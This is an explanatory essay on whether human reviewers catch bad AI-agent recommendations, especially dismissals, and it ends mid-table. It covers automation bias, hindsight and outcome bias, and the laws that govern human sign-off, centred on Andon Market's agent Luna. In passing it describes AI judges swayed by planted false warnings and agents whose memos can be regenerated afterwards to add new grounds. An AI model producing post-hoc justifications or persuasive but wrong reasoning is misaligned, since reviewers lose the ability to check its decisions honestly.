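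Some prompts also give a reviewer too little information to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. Of these, 80 involved users who had turned on automatic approval, and 31 involved an uninformative prompt, usually one that showed the command but not its effect. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. Similarly, the recommendation "Dismiss for repeated lateness" names the action but doesn't show whether the lateness happened.

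The best-known record of hasty review comes from Cigna, a large American health insurer. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna used a system that compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of accepted tests and flagged any mismatch. Company doctors then signed the denials in batches. According to internal documents, they denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said that 50 denials took ten seconds. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and disputed that its doctors rejected claims without examining them.

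One of these denials concerned a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency. When the patient appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because no earlier record showed a deficiency, but the patient could hardly have documented one without the test. An outside doctor later read the record and found the test necessary. The second Cigna doctor had reviewed the appeal individually and explained the decision in writing, so a slower review may not be enough when the reviewer accepts the reasoning behind the original decision.

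We don't know how many of the other denials were wrong. ProPublica also reported that about 80% of appealed denials in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans were overturned, but those were denials of approval before treatment, a different part of the business. Patients appealed only about one in five such denials, probably the ones they were most likely to win.

### What a high approval rate can show

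The 97% approval rate for Anthropic's permission prompts is not enough to tell whether users were paying attention, because people who refuse prompts at random can refuse as many as people who read them carefully.

You can learn more from a high approval rate if you know what share of the proposals were bad. The catch rate can't be higher than the refusal rate divided by that share. If 10% of an agent's proposals are bad and reviewers refuse 3% of all proposals, they catch at most 30% of the bad ones, even if they never refuse a sound one. If only 1% are bad, reviewers with the same refusal rate could be catching anywhere from none to all of them.

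A long series of approvals doesn't prove that people trust the agent, either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working. Users of Anthropic's agent rejected its plans far more often than its permission prompts, so they were willing to say no when a question engaged them. But many of the rejected plans may have been competent proposals for something the user didn't want, so a high refusal rate doesn't prove that users catch a high share of bad recommendations.

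The time a reviewer takes is useful evidence mainly when it is very short. Nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so an average that low is strong evidence that most approvals involved no real examination. A reviewer who keeps a dismissal file open for three hours may have been checking the shift log or doing something unrelated.

### Why people miss bad recommendations

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation despite contrary evidence. It may arise partly because people are less willing to admit they don't know something when an answer is available. In the five experiments of *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants almost stopped declining to answer when they had access to AI advice, even though the advice was usually wrong. When nothing depended on accuracy, those with the AI answered more questions than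 those without it but got fewer right, so some must have abandoned correct answers. When the researchers paid them for accuracy, participants relied on the AI less and overrode it more often, which suggests that they could judge for themselves but often hadn't made the effort.

In a dismissal, "I don't know yet" may be the most useful answer, because it leads the reviewer to call the worker or request the original records. A confident memo from the agent makes that answer feel unnecessary.

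*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) cites earlier findings that heavy workloads reduce oversight when AI errors need more scrutiny. It also cites findings that people rely more on AI for harder tasks, where it is less accurate.

Reviewers also miss more errors when errors are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools in cluttered images. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did. Reading a personnel file is a different task, but a reviewer who has approved 40 sound proposals will probably expect the next one to be sound. If so, improving an agent could lower its reviewers' catch rate. Workers might still be better off, since fewer bad proposals would reach the reviewer.

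A language model also gives written reasons, which can persuade people whether or not they are correct. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found in four experiments that participants who never learned the right answers were as easily persuaded by a model that had always been wrong as by one that had always been right. True claims were more persuasive than false ones only in back-and-forth conversations with participants who were already confident of the truth. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites an experiment in which ChatGPT's explanations made people less accurate when its answer was wrong, and another study in which people trusted a chatbot because its answers "sounded reasonable".

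Reviewers may also miss a bad decision because they agree with it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that people examine an AI's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion. This would weaken review when a human manager would have made the same decision. Petersson thought a human boss would have dismissed Andon Market's worker much earlier, and someone who believes that has little motive to check Luna's reasons.

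A direct test of whether plausible errors are harder to catch would give reviewers equally bad recommendations that differ only in how plausible they look. No such experiment on dismissals or other management decisions appears to have been published. Wilson's comparison of moderate and severe bias comes closest. Participants' choices were statistically indistinguishable from the AI's recommendations when the bias was moderate, and departed from them by roughly 10 to 15 percentage points when it was severe. This suggests that plausible errors are harder to catch, but the severe errors were larger as well as less plausible, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of plausibility. People can also miss implausible errors once approving has become a habit, as Anthropic's testers did.

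### When people override too much

A company could try to correct for this by urging reviewers to refuse more often, but they might then reject good decisions too. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment with AI advice that was right 75% of the time. Participants overrode it in 30.5% of trials, and in about two thirds of those the advice had been correct. Even if every override of wrong advice produced the right answer, accuracy would have been about 64%, compared with 75% from always following the advice.

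These figures correspond to a catch rate of 39% and a false block rate of 28%, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.3, compared with about 2.5 for the careful Reviewer A in the earlier example of 200 proposals. The experiment also varied how the advice was presented, which changed how often participants rejected it but hardly changed their ability to tell good advice from bad. In one condition, they rejected 44% of the wrong advice and 32% of the correct advice. In another, they rejected 35% of the wrong advice and 23% of the correct advice.

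Participants rejected correct advice about 2.1 times for every time they rejected wrong advice, so their overrides did more good than harm only if accepting bad advice was more than 2.1 times as harmful as rejecting good advice. That probably isn't true of most purchases, but it may well be true of a dismissal, since an employer who wrongly keeps someone can reconsider in two weeks, while a worker who wrongly loses a job may not get it back. Waiting would still burden colleagues who have to cover the missed shifts.

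*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making a decision. When people were better at the task than the AI, the combination tended to outperform both, presumably because people could tell when to ignore the AI. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and today's models are much stronger, so people now have an advantage in fewer tasks.

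Human reviewers may keep an advantage where the relevant facts never reach the model. In a case study of lending, the German research institute HIIG concluded that human judgment was indispensable in ambiguous applications. The professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed also thought they were better at assessing an applicant's particular situation, although people often think this about themselves. At Andon Market, the staff knew about conversations with the worker that Luna had no record of. A reviewer usually needs such knowledge from outside the agent's file to add anything to its recommendation.

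### A reviewer with days for one dismissal

The lowest catch rates come from rushed or high-volume reviews, which such a reviewer can avoid. Anthropic's testers saw dozens of prompts in a session, Cigna's doctors signed denials in batches, and Wilson's participants and the managers in the BCG study had about four minutes for each task or document. Someone who spends a day on one case should do much better than 14%, at least with mistakes visible in the file, such as a wrong total or a missing warning.

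Extra time helps less with errors that the case file doesn't reveal. A reviewer can reread a false shift log without learning that it is false, and studying one case won't show that the agent treats another group of workers more leniently. A reviewer who agrees with the conclusion may also be less inclined to use the extra time.

The lack of feedback probably matters more for dismissals than it did in the experiments. A programmer who approves a bad command often finds out when something breaks, but a reviewer who approves a bad dismissal may never find out, because the worker has left and the replacement turns up on time. Without feedback, participants in the persuasion experiments couldn't tell a reliable adviser from one that was always wrong, and years of reviewing might increase a manager's confidence without improving their judgment.

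The effect of paying people for accuracy is more encouraging, since it suggests that reviewers can resist an AI's advice when they would lose something by making a mistake. But a wrongful dismissal harms the worker far more than the person who approves it. If a reviewer who refuses a dismissal has to find cover for the next missed shift, it is in the reviewer's interest to approve it, however many days the company allows for the review.

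## Can reviewers tell a sound decision from one that only looks right afterwards?

A reviewer with plenty of time and no stake in the result still looks back on a worker's conduct knowing what it led to, which can distort judgment in two ways. Hindsight bias is the tendency to think an outcome was more foreseeable than it was, once people know it. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the decision-maker knew at the time. Suppose a shop owner gives an unpunctual assistant another month, and the assistant then fails to open the shop on the busiest day of the year. If the owner thinks "I should have seen that coming", that may be hindsight bias. It is outcome bias if the owner accepts that the risk looked small but now calls the decision careless anyway.

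### How knowing the result changes the past

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the founding experiments on hindsight bias in 1975 in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, reprinted 2003). Groups of people, mostly students in Israel, read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas that began in 1814. Some also read a final sentence reporting one of four possible results, which for most of them was false. Everyone then estimated how likely each result had been, given the facts in the passage. In one group, readers who saw only the passage gave a British victory a 34% chance, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. In all 24 comparisons of this kind, reporting a result made it seem more likely, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

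The reported result also changed which facts seemed to matter. The passage mentioned that British officers had learned caution only after serious defeats. Readers who thought the British had won rated this fact's relevance at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, while those who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.1.

Fischhoff then told new participants a result and asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. They still overestimated its likelihood by 9.2 points. Others were told the result and asked to guess how students who had never heard it would answer. Their guesses were 8.7 points too high. Both groups had trouble setting aside what they knew.

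Later research mostly supports the general finding. Roese and Vohs (2012) counted more than 800 papers on hindsight bias and listed labor disputes among the areas where researchers had found it. Fischhoff's review, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), treats the bias as a form of overconfidence, in which people underestimate how much they have to learn.

The original experiments have a weaker replication record. FORRT's replication database, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists one successful replication and two failed ones. In the successful one, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested 890 people and found a moderate effect of 0.60 standard deviations. *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025) found no significant effect among 431 Brazilians, and the effect pooled across all comparisons was only 0.12.

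The size of hindsight bias may depend on how researchers ask the question. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants who already knew the result initially gave it an average probability of 59%. When asked to judge again as if they didn't know the result, they gave an average of 49%, a drop about as large as the usual bias. Fischhoff's participants answered only once, so they may not have noticed how much the two questions differed. A company could therefore ask its reviewers both what the record shows now and what a manager would have concluded from it two months earlier.

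### Judging the surgeon by the patient

In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988), 20 students rated medical decisions on a scale from −3 to 3. In one case, a physician went ahead with a bypass operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, although 8% of patients died from the operation. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. They had all the information the physician had, so the result added no information about the quality of the decision.

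The researchers asked eight of the students whether results ought to count when judging a decision, and seven said no. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the results, but all four had rated the successful decisions higher.

Outcome bias has held up better than Fischhoff's original experiments. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023), 692 people each read only one version of the bypass case. They rated the physician's decision 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure. The bias also appeared among the 44 participants who said that results should not count. The survey dataset *Twin-2K-500* (2025) reports a similar gap, 1.66 against 0.88, among more than 2,000 people. In that survey, the successful operation appears to have carried the 8% risk of death and the failed one 2%. If so, people rated the riskier decision higher because the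 patient survived.

Aiyer and colleagues also asked whether most people in the same situation would have chosen the operation. On a five-point scale, participants' average answer was 4.04 when the operation succeeded and 3.78 when it failed. The difference is small, but it means that people's belief that anyone would have done the same depends partly on the outcome. A company that defends a dismissal by saying any manager would have made it should therefore ask whether its managers thought so before they knew the outcome.

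Baron and Hershey point out that when the person judging a decision has no better source, a bad result can be evidence about what the decision-maker knew or overlooked. If a company knows nothing about why its reviewer approved ten dismissals, and a court later finds eight of them unlawful, the company has good reason to doubt the reviewer. The more fully a reviewer records the facts and reasons behind an approval, the less anyone needs to rely on the result.

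### Machines as decision-makers and as judges

People also judge a machine's decisions by their results. In *Ain't blaming you* (Ismagilova and Ploner, 2025), one participant delegated a risky investment to another, who could decide personally or leave the choice to an algorithm. The first participant then rewarded or penalized the second. The investment's result strongly influenced the reward whether the second participant or the algorithm had made the choice.

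*Hiding Behind Machines* (2021) found that after a bad result, people judged those who had delegated a task to a machine less harshly than those who had delegated it to a person. After a good result, they judged both groups the same. If this holds for employers, a company could face less criticism for a bad dismissal that began with an agent than for one that began with a supervisor, and its reviewers would have less to fear from approving the agent's decision.

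Using a second AI system to judge the first would not necessarily remove these biases. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists "fallacy oversight" among the known faults of language models used as judges. A model with this fault ignores errors in the reasoning and judges only whether the final result is correct, which resembles outcome bias. It could approve a dismissal it judged to be deserved even if the agent had misread the handbook in its memo.

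An early hint can also sway a model that can check the facts. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) gives an example in which two AI judges inspected a finished database transfer and confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. One had already received a false warning, supposedly from an expert, and it failed the transfer with a score of 0.70, while the other gave it 0.99. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret evidence to fit a conclusion one already has, and it did not involve hindsight. But a reviewer who opens a file headed "recommend dismissal" also sees the conclusion before the evidence.

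### How hindsight enters an advance review

A reviewer who examines a dismissal before it takes effect can't be influenced by its result, because there isn't one yet. Hindsight still affects the review through the worker's record, because every incident in it is in the past and somebody has selected them to support a conclusion.

Luna's case for dismissal included a snack purchase that Luna had at first approved and late arrivals that, according to TechFeed, it had mostly not recorded. Few of these events had consequences at the time, but listed under a recommendation to dismiss, they look like a steady decline. Fischhoff's readers similarly decided that the officers' caution had been important all along.

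Small incidents are easy to find once somebody looks for them. Suppose an ordinary employee has a 5% chance on each shift of some minor lapse, such as buying something without permission. After 23 shifts, 69% of ordinary employees would have at least one lapse on record, and about a third would have two or more. A manager who wanted to dismiss one of them could search four months of messages and list the lapses. To judge how strong this evidence is, the reviewer needs a comparison, such as the same search of a colleague's messages.

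Seventeen late arrivals are much stronger evidence of a pattern than one, so it is reasonable for a reviewer to see a pattern in them. But the reviewer may wrongly assume that it was just as clear after the fourth, or that the worker must have recognized it while the boss kept replying "no worries". A reviewer can guard against this by reading the whole history in date order, including the shifts that went well and what the manager wrote after each late arrival.

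### Would a human boss have acted "much sooner"?

The Next Web quotes Petersson as saying "a human boss would probably fire them much sooner". He offered this as reassurance that an AI manager would not be more ruthless than a person. But he said it in August, when he could see the record of all 23 shifts. None of the coverage quotes anyone at Andon Labs saying in May or June that a normal boss would have dismissed the worker by then.

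Petersson was estimating what someone without his knowledge would have decided, and Fischhoff's participants were off by 8.7 points on the same task. That figure comes from students judging wars and therapy patients, so it does not show how much to discount Petersson's confidence, but it is a reason to look for evidence from the time of the decision.

There is a little evidence of how human managers would have acted. The only ones whose behavior we can observe, the worker's bosses at Andon Labs, were not especially quick to act. They did not end the job themselves before they raised the matter with Luna. They may have waited for the sake of the experiment, a reason the owner of an ordinary shop would not have had.

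For the most part, reviewers don't need hindsight to see a problem in 17 late arrivals out of 23 shifts. The tally was complete before the decision, so it doesn't depend on anyone's later claim to have predicted the lateness. If an ordinary employee were late for one shift in five, the chance of 17 or more late arrivals in 23 shifts would be less than one in 20 million. Bad luck can't explain the record, and a manager could reasonably expect the lateness to continue.

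The tally even shows that a boss should have acted earlier. The worker was on time only six times, so the third late arrival came by the ninth shift. The shop opened on April 1, and Andon Labs announced the dismissal on August 14, the 136th day. Those days fit into five periods of 30 days or less, so at least one period must have included four late arrivals. The worker therefore passed the handbook's threshold of three late arrivals in 30 days, whatever the order of the shifts, unless Luna's friendly replies had excused some of them.

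However, the penalty at that threshold was a formal warning. Dismissal required further lateness after the warning, so its date would have depended on how the worker responded. Someone who learns in the third week that their job is at risk may start arriving on time. A competent human boss would very probably have warned the worker much sooner, but it is much less certain that the boss would also have had to fire them.

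Andon Labs could test part of the claim by giving experienced managers the record as it stood after the ninth shift and asking what they would do. If most chose dismissal, Petersson would be right about human bosses. The test still couldn't show how the worker would have reacted to a prompt, serious warning.

### The result nobody sees

Luna first recommended a formal warning and later offered a two-week improvement plan as an alternative, but nobody will find out whether either would have worked. If the company had kept the worker and the lateness had continued, everyone would have noticed the next time the shop opened late.

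Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues described it in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) with the example of judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial. The records show the mistake when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but not when a judge jails someone who would have behaved well.

Suppose a company's agent recommends dismissing 100 workers for lateness. After a final warning, 60 of them would start arriving on time and the other 40 would keep arriving late. A decision is a mistake if it dismisses someone who would have improved after a warning, or warns someone who then keeps arriving late. Reviewer D approves every dismissal. Reviewer E looks into each case and dismisses 50 workers, 20 of whom would have improved. E warns the other 50, and 10 of them keep arriving late. Reviewer F warns everyone.

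| Reviewer | Dismissed | Warned | Mistakes the company sees | Mistakes it never sees | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 100 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| E | 50 | 50 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| F | 0 | 100 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

Reviewer D makes the most mistakes, but the company sees none of them. Reviewer E makes half as many and has to explain ten of them. If the company promotes reviewers on their visible results, it will promote D, and E will learn to approve more dismissals.

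The replacements make D look even better. If 80% of new employees are punctual, 80 of D's 100 dismissals will lead to a punctual replacement, and a manager affected by outcome bias will consider those 80 good decisions. But in 48 of them, the dismissed employee would have become punctual after a warning.

Mistakenly warning a worker is less serious than mistakenly dismissing one, because the company can still dismiss the worker if the warning fails. A dismissal can also be fair even if a warning would have worked, since employers don't have to give endless chances. The example shows only that a record with no visible mistakes is very weak evidence that a reviewer chooses well between warning and dismissal.

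A large employer can estimate the hidden mistakes by assigning cases to its reviewers at random, so that D and F see similar workers. Since 60 of F's 100 workers improve after a warning, roughly 60 of the workers D dismissed would probably have improved too. A shop with three employees can't make this comparison, but it can choose the option that lets it learn more about the worker. Andon Labs would have learned more about this worker from two weeks on an improvement plan than from any number of replays on other models.

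Andon Labs could answer that it already had this information. MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store* reports the company's statement that the problems continued despite repeated warnings. Failed warnings are good evidence that another would fail too. But Luna kept forgiving the lateness, which would have undermined any warning from the staff, and nobody had tried a warning that Luna also enforced.

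### What courts do with later knowledge

Courts have to judge dismissals months or years afterwards, often with evidence that nobody had at the time, so they have developed rules about what that evidence can prove. In *Devis v. Atkins* (1977), a British company dismissed the manager of its abattoir for disregarding its policy on buying animals. It then found evidence that he had also been dishonest, and argued that this made the dismissal fair. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that an employer has to justify a dismissal by what it knew, or should have known, at the time. Later discoveries could reduce the manager's compensation, even to nothing, but they couldn't make the decision reasonable. But in *West Midlands Co-operative Society v. Tipton* (1986), the same court held that facts that emerge during an internal appeal do count, because the employer is then deciding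 whether to stand by the dismissal.

A company could apply the rule in *Devis* by saving a dated copy of everything the reviewer saw and judging the approval only on that copy and anything a reasonable check would have uncovered. Learning a month later that the dismissed worker had also been stealing would not make a careless approval sound. The rule also protects a careful reviewer who approved a dismissal on convincing evidence that later proved to be forged.

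*Polkey v. A E Dayton Services* (1987) deals with an employer who skips a step and says it made no difference. Polkey drove a van for a company that was reorganizing. His manager told him he was redundant and sent him home without consulting him first. The lower courts accepted the dismissal because consulting him would not have changed the result. The House of Lords rejected that reasoning and held that a tribunal must ask whether the employer acted reasonably at the time. Skipping the procedure is reasonable only in exceptional cases, where the employer could already see that it would be useless. Parliament partly reversed the rule in 2004 and restored it in 2009.

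The likely outcome of a fair procedure still affects compensation. If an unfairly dismissed worker lost £10,000, and the tribunal finds a 70% chance that a fair procedure would also have led to dismissal, it can reduce the award to £3,000. This handles uncertainty better than simply stating that the worker would have lost the job anyway. A company that discovers its reviewer never heard the worker's side should record the review as a failure and separately estimate the chance that a hearing would have changed the decision. Andon Labs might estimate that chance at 10%, but it would have to justify the number.

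American law has a similar rule in discrimination cases. Christine McKennon had worked for a Nashville newspaper for about 30 years when it dismissed her at 62. She sued for age discrimination. During the lawsuit, she admitted that she had copied confidential documents, and the newspaper argued that it would have fired her for that if it had known. In *McKennon v. Nashville Banner* (1995), the US Supreme Court unanimously held that this did not defeat her claim, because an employer can't have acted on something it didn't know. But the discovery limited what she could recover. An employee in her position usually can't get the job back, and back pay normally stops on the day the employer learned of the misconduct. For these limits to apply, the employer must prove that the misconduct was serious enough that it would have dismissed the employee for that alone. California's supreme court took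 a similar approach to the state's discrimination law in *Salas v. Sierra Chemical* (2014).

This matters more when an AI agent writes the reasons. A human manager who invents a better explanation after a complaint has to remember it and repeat it under oath. A company can rerun its agent on the same messages and, within a minute, get a longer memo with grounds that nobody considered before the dismissal. The company should keep the original memo and the reviewer's reasons unchanged, and date anything written later.

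The claim that a human boss would have done the same is closest to the "same decision" defense in American law. In *Mt. Healthy City School District v. Doyle* (1977), a school board decided not to renew a teacher's contract, partly because he had told a radio station about a memo on teachers' dress. The courts treated his call to the station as protected speech, but the board also had lawful complaints, including obscene gestures he had made to students. The Supreme Court held that the teacher first had to show that the protected speech was a substantial or motivating factor in the decision. The board then had to prove that it would have made the same decision if he had not made the call.

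*Mt. Healthy* concerned a public employer and free speech, but California uses a version of the defense for workplace discrimination. In *Harris v. City of Santa Monica* (2013), a bus driver had been in two avoidable accidents and had twice failed to give enough notice that she would be late. The city dismissed her shortly after she told a supervisor that she was pregnant. The state's supreme court held that if discrimination was a substantial motivating factor, the city could avoid paying damages by proving that it would have dismissed her anyway at that time, not just that her record could have justified it. She could still obtain an order against further discrimination and possibly her legal costs.

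No report suggests an unlawful motive at Andon Market, so the company does not need this defense in court. Its reviewers could still adopt the same burden of proof. Anyone who claims that a human manager would have decided the same should have to show it with decisions that human managers at the company made about similar lateness before this worker's case. If there are no such decisions, as may be true of a shop that an AI has run since its first day, the reviewer should not use the comparison as a reason for approval.

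## What does the law ask of the human who signs off?

Courts judge a dismissal after it has happened, while laws on automated decisions set out what a person must do before a company can treat an AI's decision as a human one. These laws differ on whether the reviewer must look beyond the AI's output, hear from the worker or have the power to reject the decision. Most would probably not accept the approval of a manager who had read only the AI's summary.

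### California's No Robo Bosses Act

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on September 30, 2026, less than seven weeks after Andon Labs announced the dismissal at Andon Market. The act takes effect on July 1, 2027. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) note in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* that no other US state has such a law.

The act, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), forbids employers from relying solely on an automated decision system when they discipline or dismiss someone. Such a system uses AI or statistics to produce a "simplified output", such as a score or a recommendation, that assists or replaces human judgment and materially affects people. An agent like Luna would almost certainly count because it recommends dismissals. The act has no exception for small employers.

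An employer may rely "primarily" on the system if a human corroborates the decision. The act doesn't define "primarily", as the Business Software Alliance (2026), a software trade group, pointed out in a letter opposing the bill. A court could ask how much weight the manager gave the recommendation, or whether the manager would have dismissed the worker without it. Under the second test, an employer could avoid the review by arguing that its managers would have fired the worker anyway, much as Petersson said of human bosses in general. The more a company steers its agent, the more easily it can also claim that the act doesn't apply. Andon Labs, for example, could have argued that its own staff made the decision, because they had supplied the decisive fact and asked the leading question.

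To corroborate the decision, the reviewer may use the data behind the AI's output "or other relevant corroborating or supporting information", such as personnel files, managers' evaluations or witness interviews. The "or" allows a reviewer to check a recommendation against only the shift log the agent used, which won't reveal an error in the log itself. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947 (McNerney)* (2026) describes a stricter June draft that required the reviewer to conduct "an independent investigation", but those words are missing from the final text. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) tells employers that the reviewer will need to go through evaluations, personnel files, work product, peer reviews and interviews. That is good advice, but the act says only that supporting information "may include" them.

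A reviewer trying to corroborate 17 late arrivals will look mainly for evidence that they happened. The act doesn't require anyone to check how the company treated other people who were late, or to ask the worker for an explanation.

If the employer can't corroborate the output, or the reviewer finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it to make the decision. This gives the reviewer formal power, because a superior can't lawfully rely on a recommendation the reviewer has rejected. But the employer can still dismiss the worker on other evidence, and under at-will employment it rarely needs much. The act also lets the manager who wants the dismissal serve as the reviewer.

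An employer that relied primarily on the system must give the worker a separate written notice when it announces the decision. The notice must state that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output, name a person to contact, and explain the worker's right to a description of their own data that the system used. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows that an earlier version of the bill would have given workers a copy of the most recent 12 months of that data. Under either version, the worker learns about the system too late to correct an error before the review.

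The penalty is $500 per violation, about two days' rent for Andon Market. The state's labor commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the act, and in court they can also seek injunctions, punitive damages and legal costs. Workers can't sue under the act. An earlier version let them, but the legislature removed that right, according to CalMatters' record.

The burden of proof may help workers more than the penalty does. Once somebody shows that an employer used an automated system for "a disciplinary or deactivation decision", the employer must prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the act. "Deactivation" appears to be left over from earlier drafts, which listed it alongside termination. A court would probably apply the rule to dismissals too, since the same sentence later mentions termination, but an employer could dispute that reading.

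### The privacy agency's test

California's privacy rules describe the reviewer's job more exactly. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) took effect on January 1, 2026, and businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions, including dismissals, must comply with the rules on it from January 1, 2027. The rules cover technology that replaces human decision-making, or substantially replaces it, which means that a business uses the output without human involvement. As the Business Software Alliance summarizes the definition, a person is involved only if they:

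- know how to interpret and use the output;
- review and analyze the output together with other information relevant to the decision;
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

A company whose reviewers do all of this is exempt from these rules under what the National Law Review calls the "human involvement" exception. Otherwise, the company must tell people in advance how it will use the technology, and must generally let them opt out or appeal to a human who considers what they submit.

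The test requires more of the reviewer than SB 947 does, because the reviewer must have authority and analyze more than the AI's output. Its weakness is that a company first judges for itself whether its reviewers qualify, and if it decides they do, it doesn't have to send a notice. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Draft Text of Regulations* (2024) would have avoided this by also covering technology whose output was a "key factor" in a human decision. According to the Business Software Alliance, the agency heard the objection that employers could rely heavily on software and keep a nominal reviewer, but it chose the narrower definition, partly to make the rules simpler for businesses. SB 947's phrase "primarily relies" restores much of the broader approach for dismissals.

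The privacy rules also cover only businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of roughly $26 million, so they don't apply to most single shops.

### Article 22 and the drivers

Since 2018, Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree, as a dismissal does. A company can make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if a law authorizes it or if the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

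Companies therefore have a reason to argue that a human took part. Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a token gesture isn't enough. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score can itself count as the decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. An AI agent's recommendation might also count if the manager almost always follows it, although *SCHUFA* concerned a score that one company supplied to another.

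The Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered what counts as human review in a ruling of April 4, 2023. According to WageIndicator's case summary *April 2023*, Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, which cost them a significant part of their income. Uber replied that a specialist team in Kraków had examined the cases, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021.

Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* reports that the appeal court rejected Uber's "human in the loop" argument and found the reviews only a symbolic act. Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge the reviewers had, and nobody from the company had spoken to the drivers before it ended their work. This reasoning didn't depend on whether the drivers had committed fraud, so a review can fail the court's test even when the worker deserved to lose the work.

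The court ordered Uber to give the drivers enough information to understand and challenge the decisions, and it didn't let the company withhold relevant information as a trade secret. In October 2023, a lower court found that Uber had failed to comply in the case of two drivers. The drivers' union, ADCU, reports the result in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*. The penalty was for disobeying a court order, so it isn't directly comparable to SB 947's $500, but it shows what a court can do once workers can bring a case.

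A parallel case against the ride-hailing company Ola concerned pay deductions and fraud scores, not dismissals. The UK Human Rights Blog (2021) reports that the drivers' lawyer knew of no earlier case in which a court had found workers subject to automated decisions under Article 22. Ola's system had deducted pay for trips it classified as invalid, and no human took part, so the judges had no review to assess. In 2023, the appeal court also applied Article 22 to the fraud scores and earnings profiles that Ola used in allocating rides.

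### Newer rules in the EU and Britain

The EU's AI Act classifies systems meant for dismissal decisions as high-risk. Article 14 requires their developers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires employers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties were to apply to employment systems from August 2, 2026, but that year the EU postponed them to December 2, 2027.

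Article 14 mostly covers what a reviewer can do, with little on what they must do in a particular case. The act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. In general, nobody may act on such a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. The act doesn't require this for dismissals.

The Platform Work Directive, which EU countries had to put into national law by December 2, 2026, comes closer. It requires a human to make any decision to suspend or end a platform worker's account or contract. The worker must receive written reasons by the day the decision takes effect and can request a review, which the platform has to answer within two weeks. The platform also needs enough competent staff with the authority to override its systems, and may not dismiss or discipline them for using that authority. SB 947 doesn't expressly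 protect a reviewer who refuses to sign off. But the directive covers only digital labor platforms such as Uber, so it probably wouldn't help the baristas at Andon Labs' café in Stockholm.

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU and amended it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of someone's behavior or characteristics. The act also made automated decisions easier to justify. Unless a decision relies on sensitive data, such as health records, a company can generally make it without a human if it informs the person and lets them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

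The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, had already said in its guidance on AI that reviewers should take an active part and weigh the recommendation. They should consider all the available input data and other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to go against the system.

### A manager who reads only the summary

Suppose an AI agent recommends dismissing an assistant for repeated lateness. The manager has the training and authority to refuse, but spends five minutes on the agent's one-page summary, opens nothing else and approves. In the table, each law is assumed to be in force and to cover the employer.

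| Law | Does the review count? | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| SB 947 | No. The manager checked the AI's output against nothing. | The employer may not use the recommendation. |
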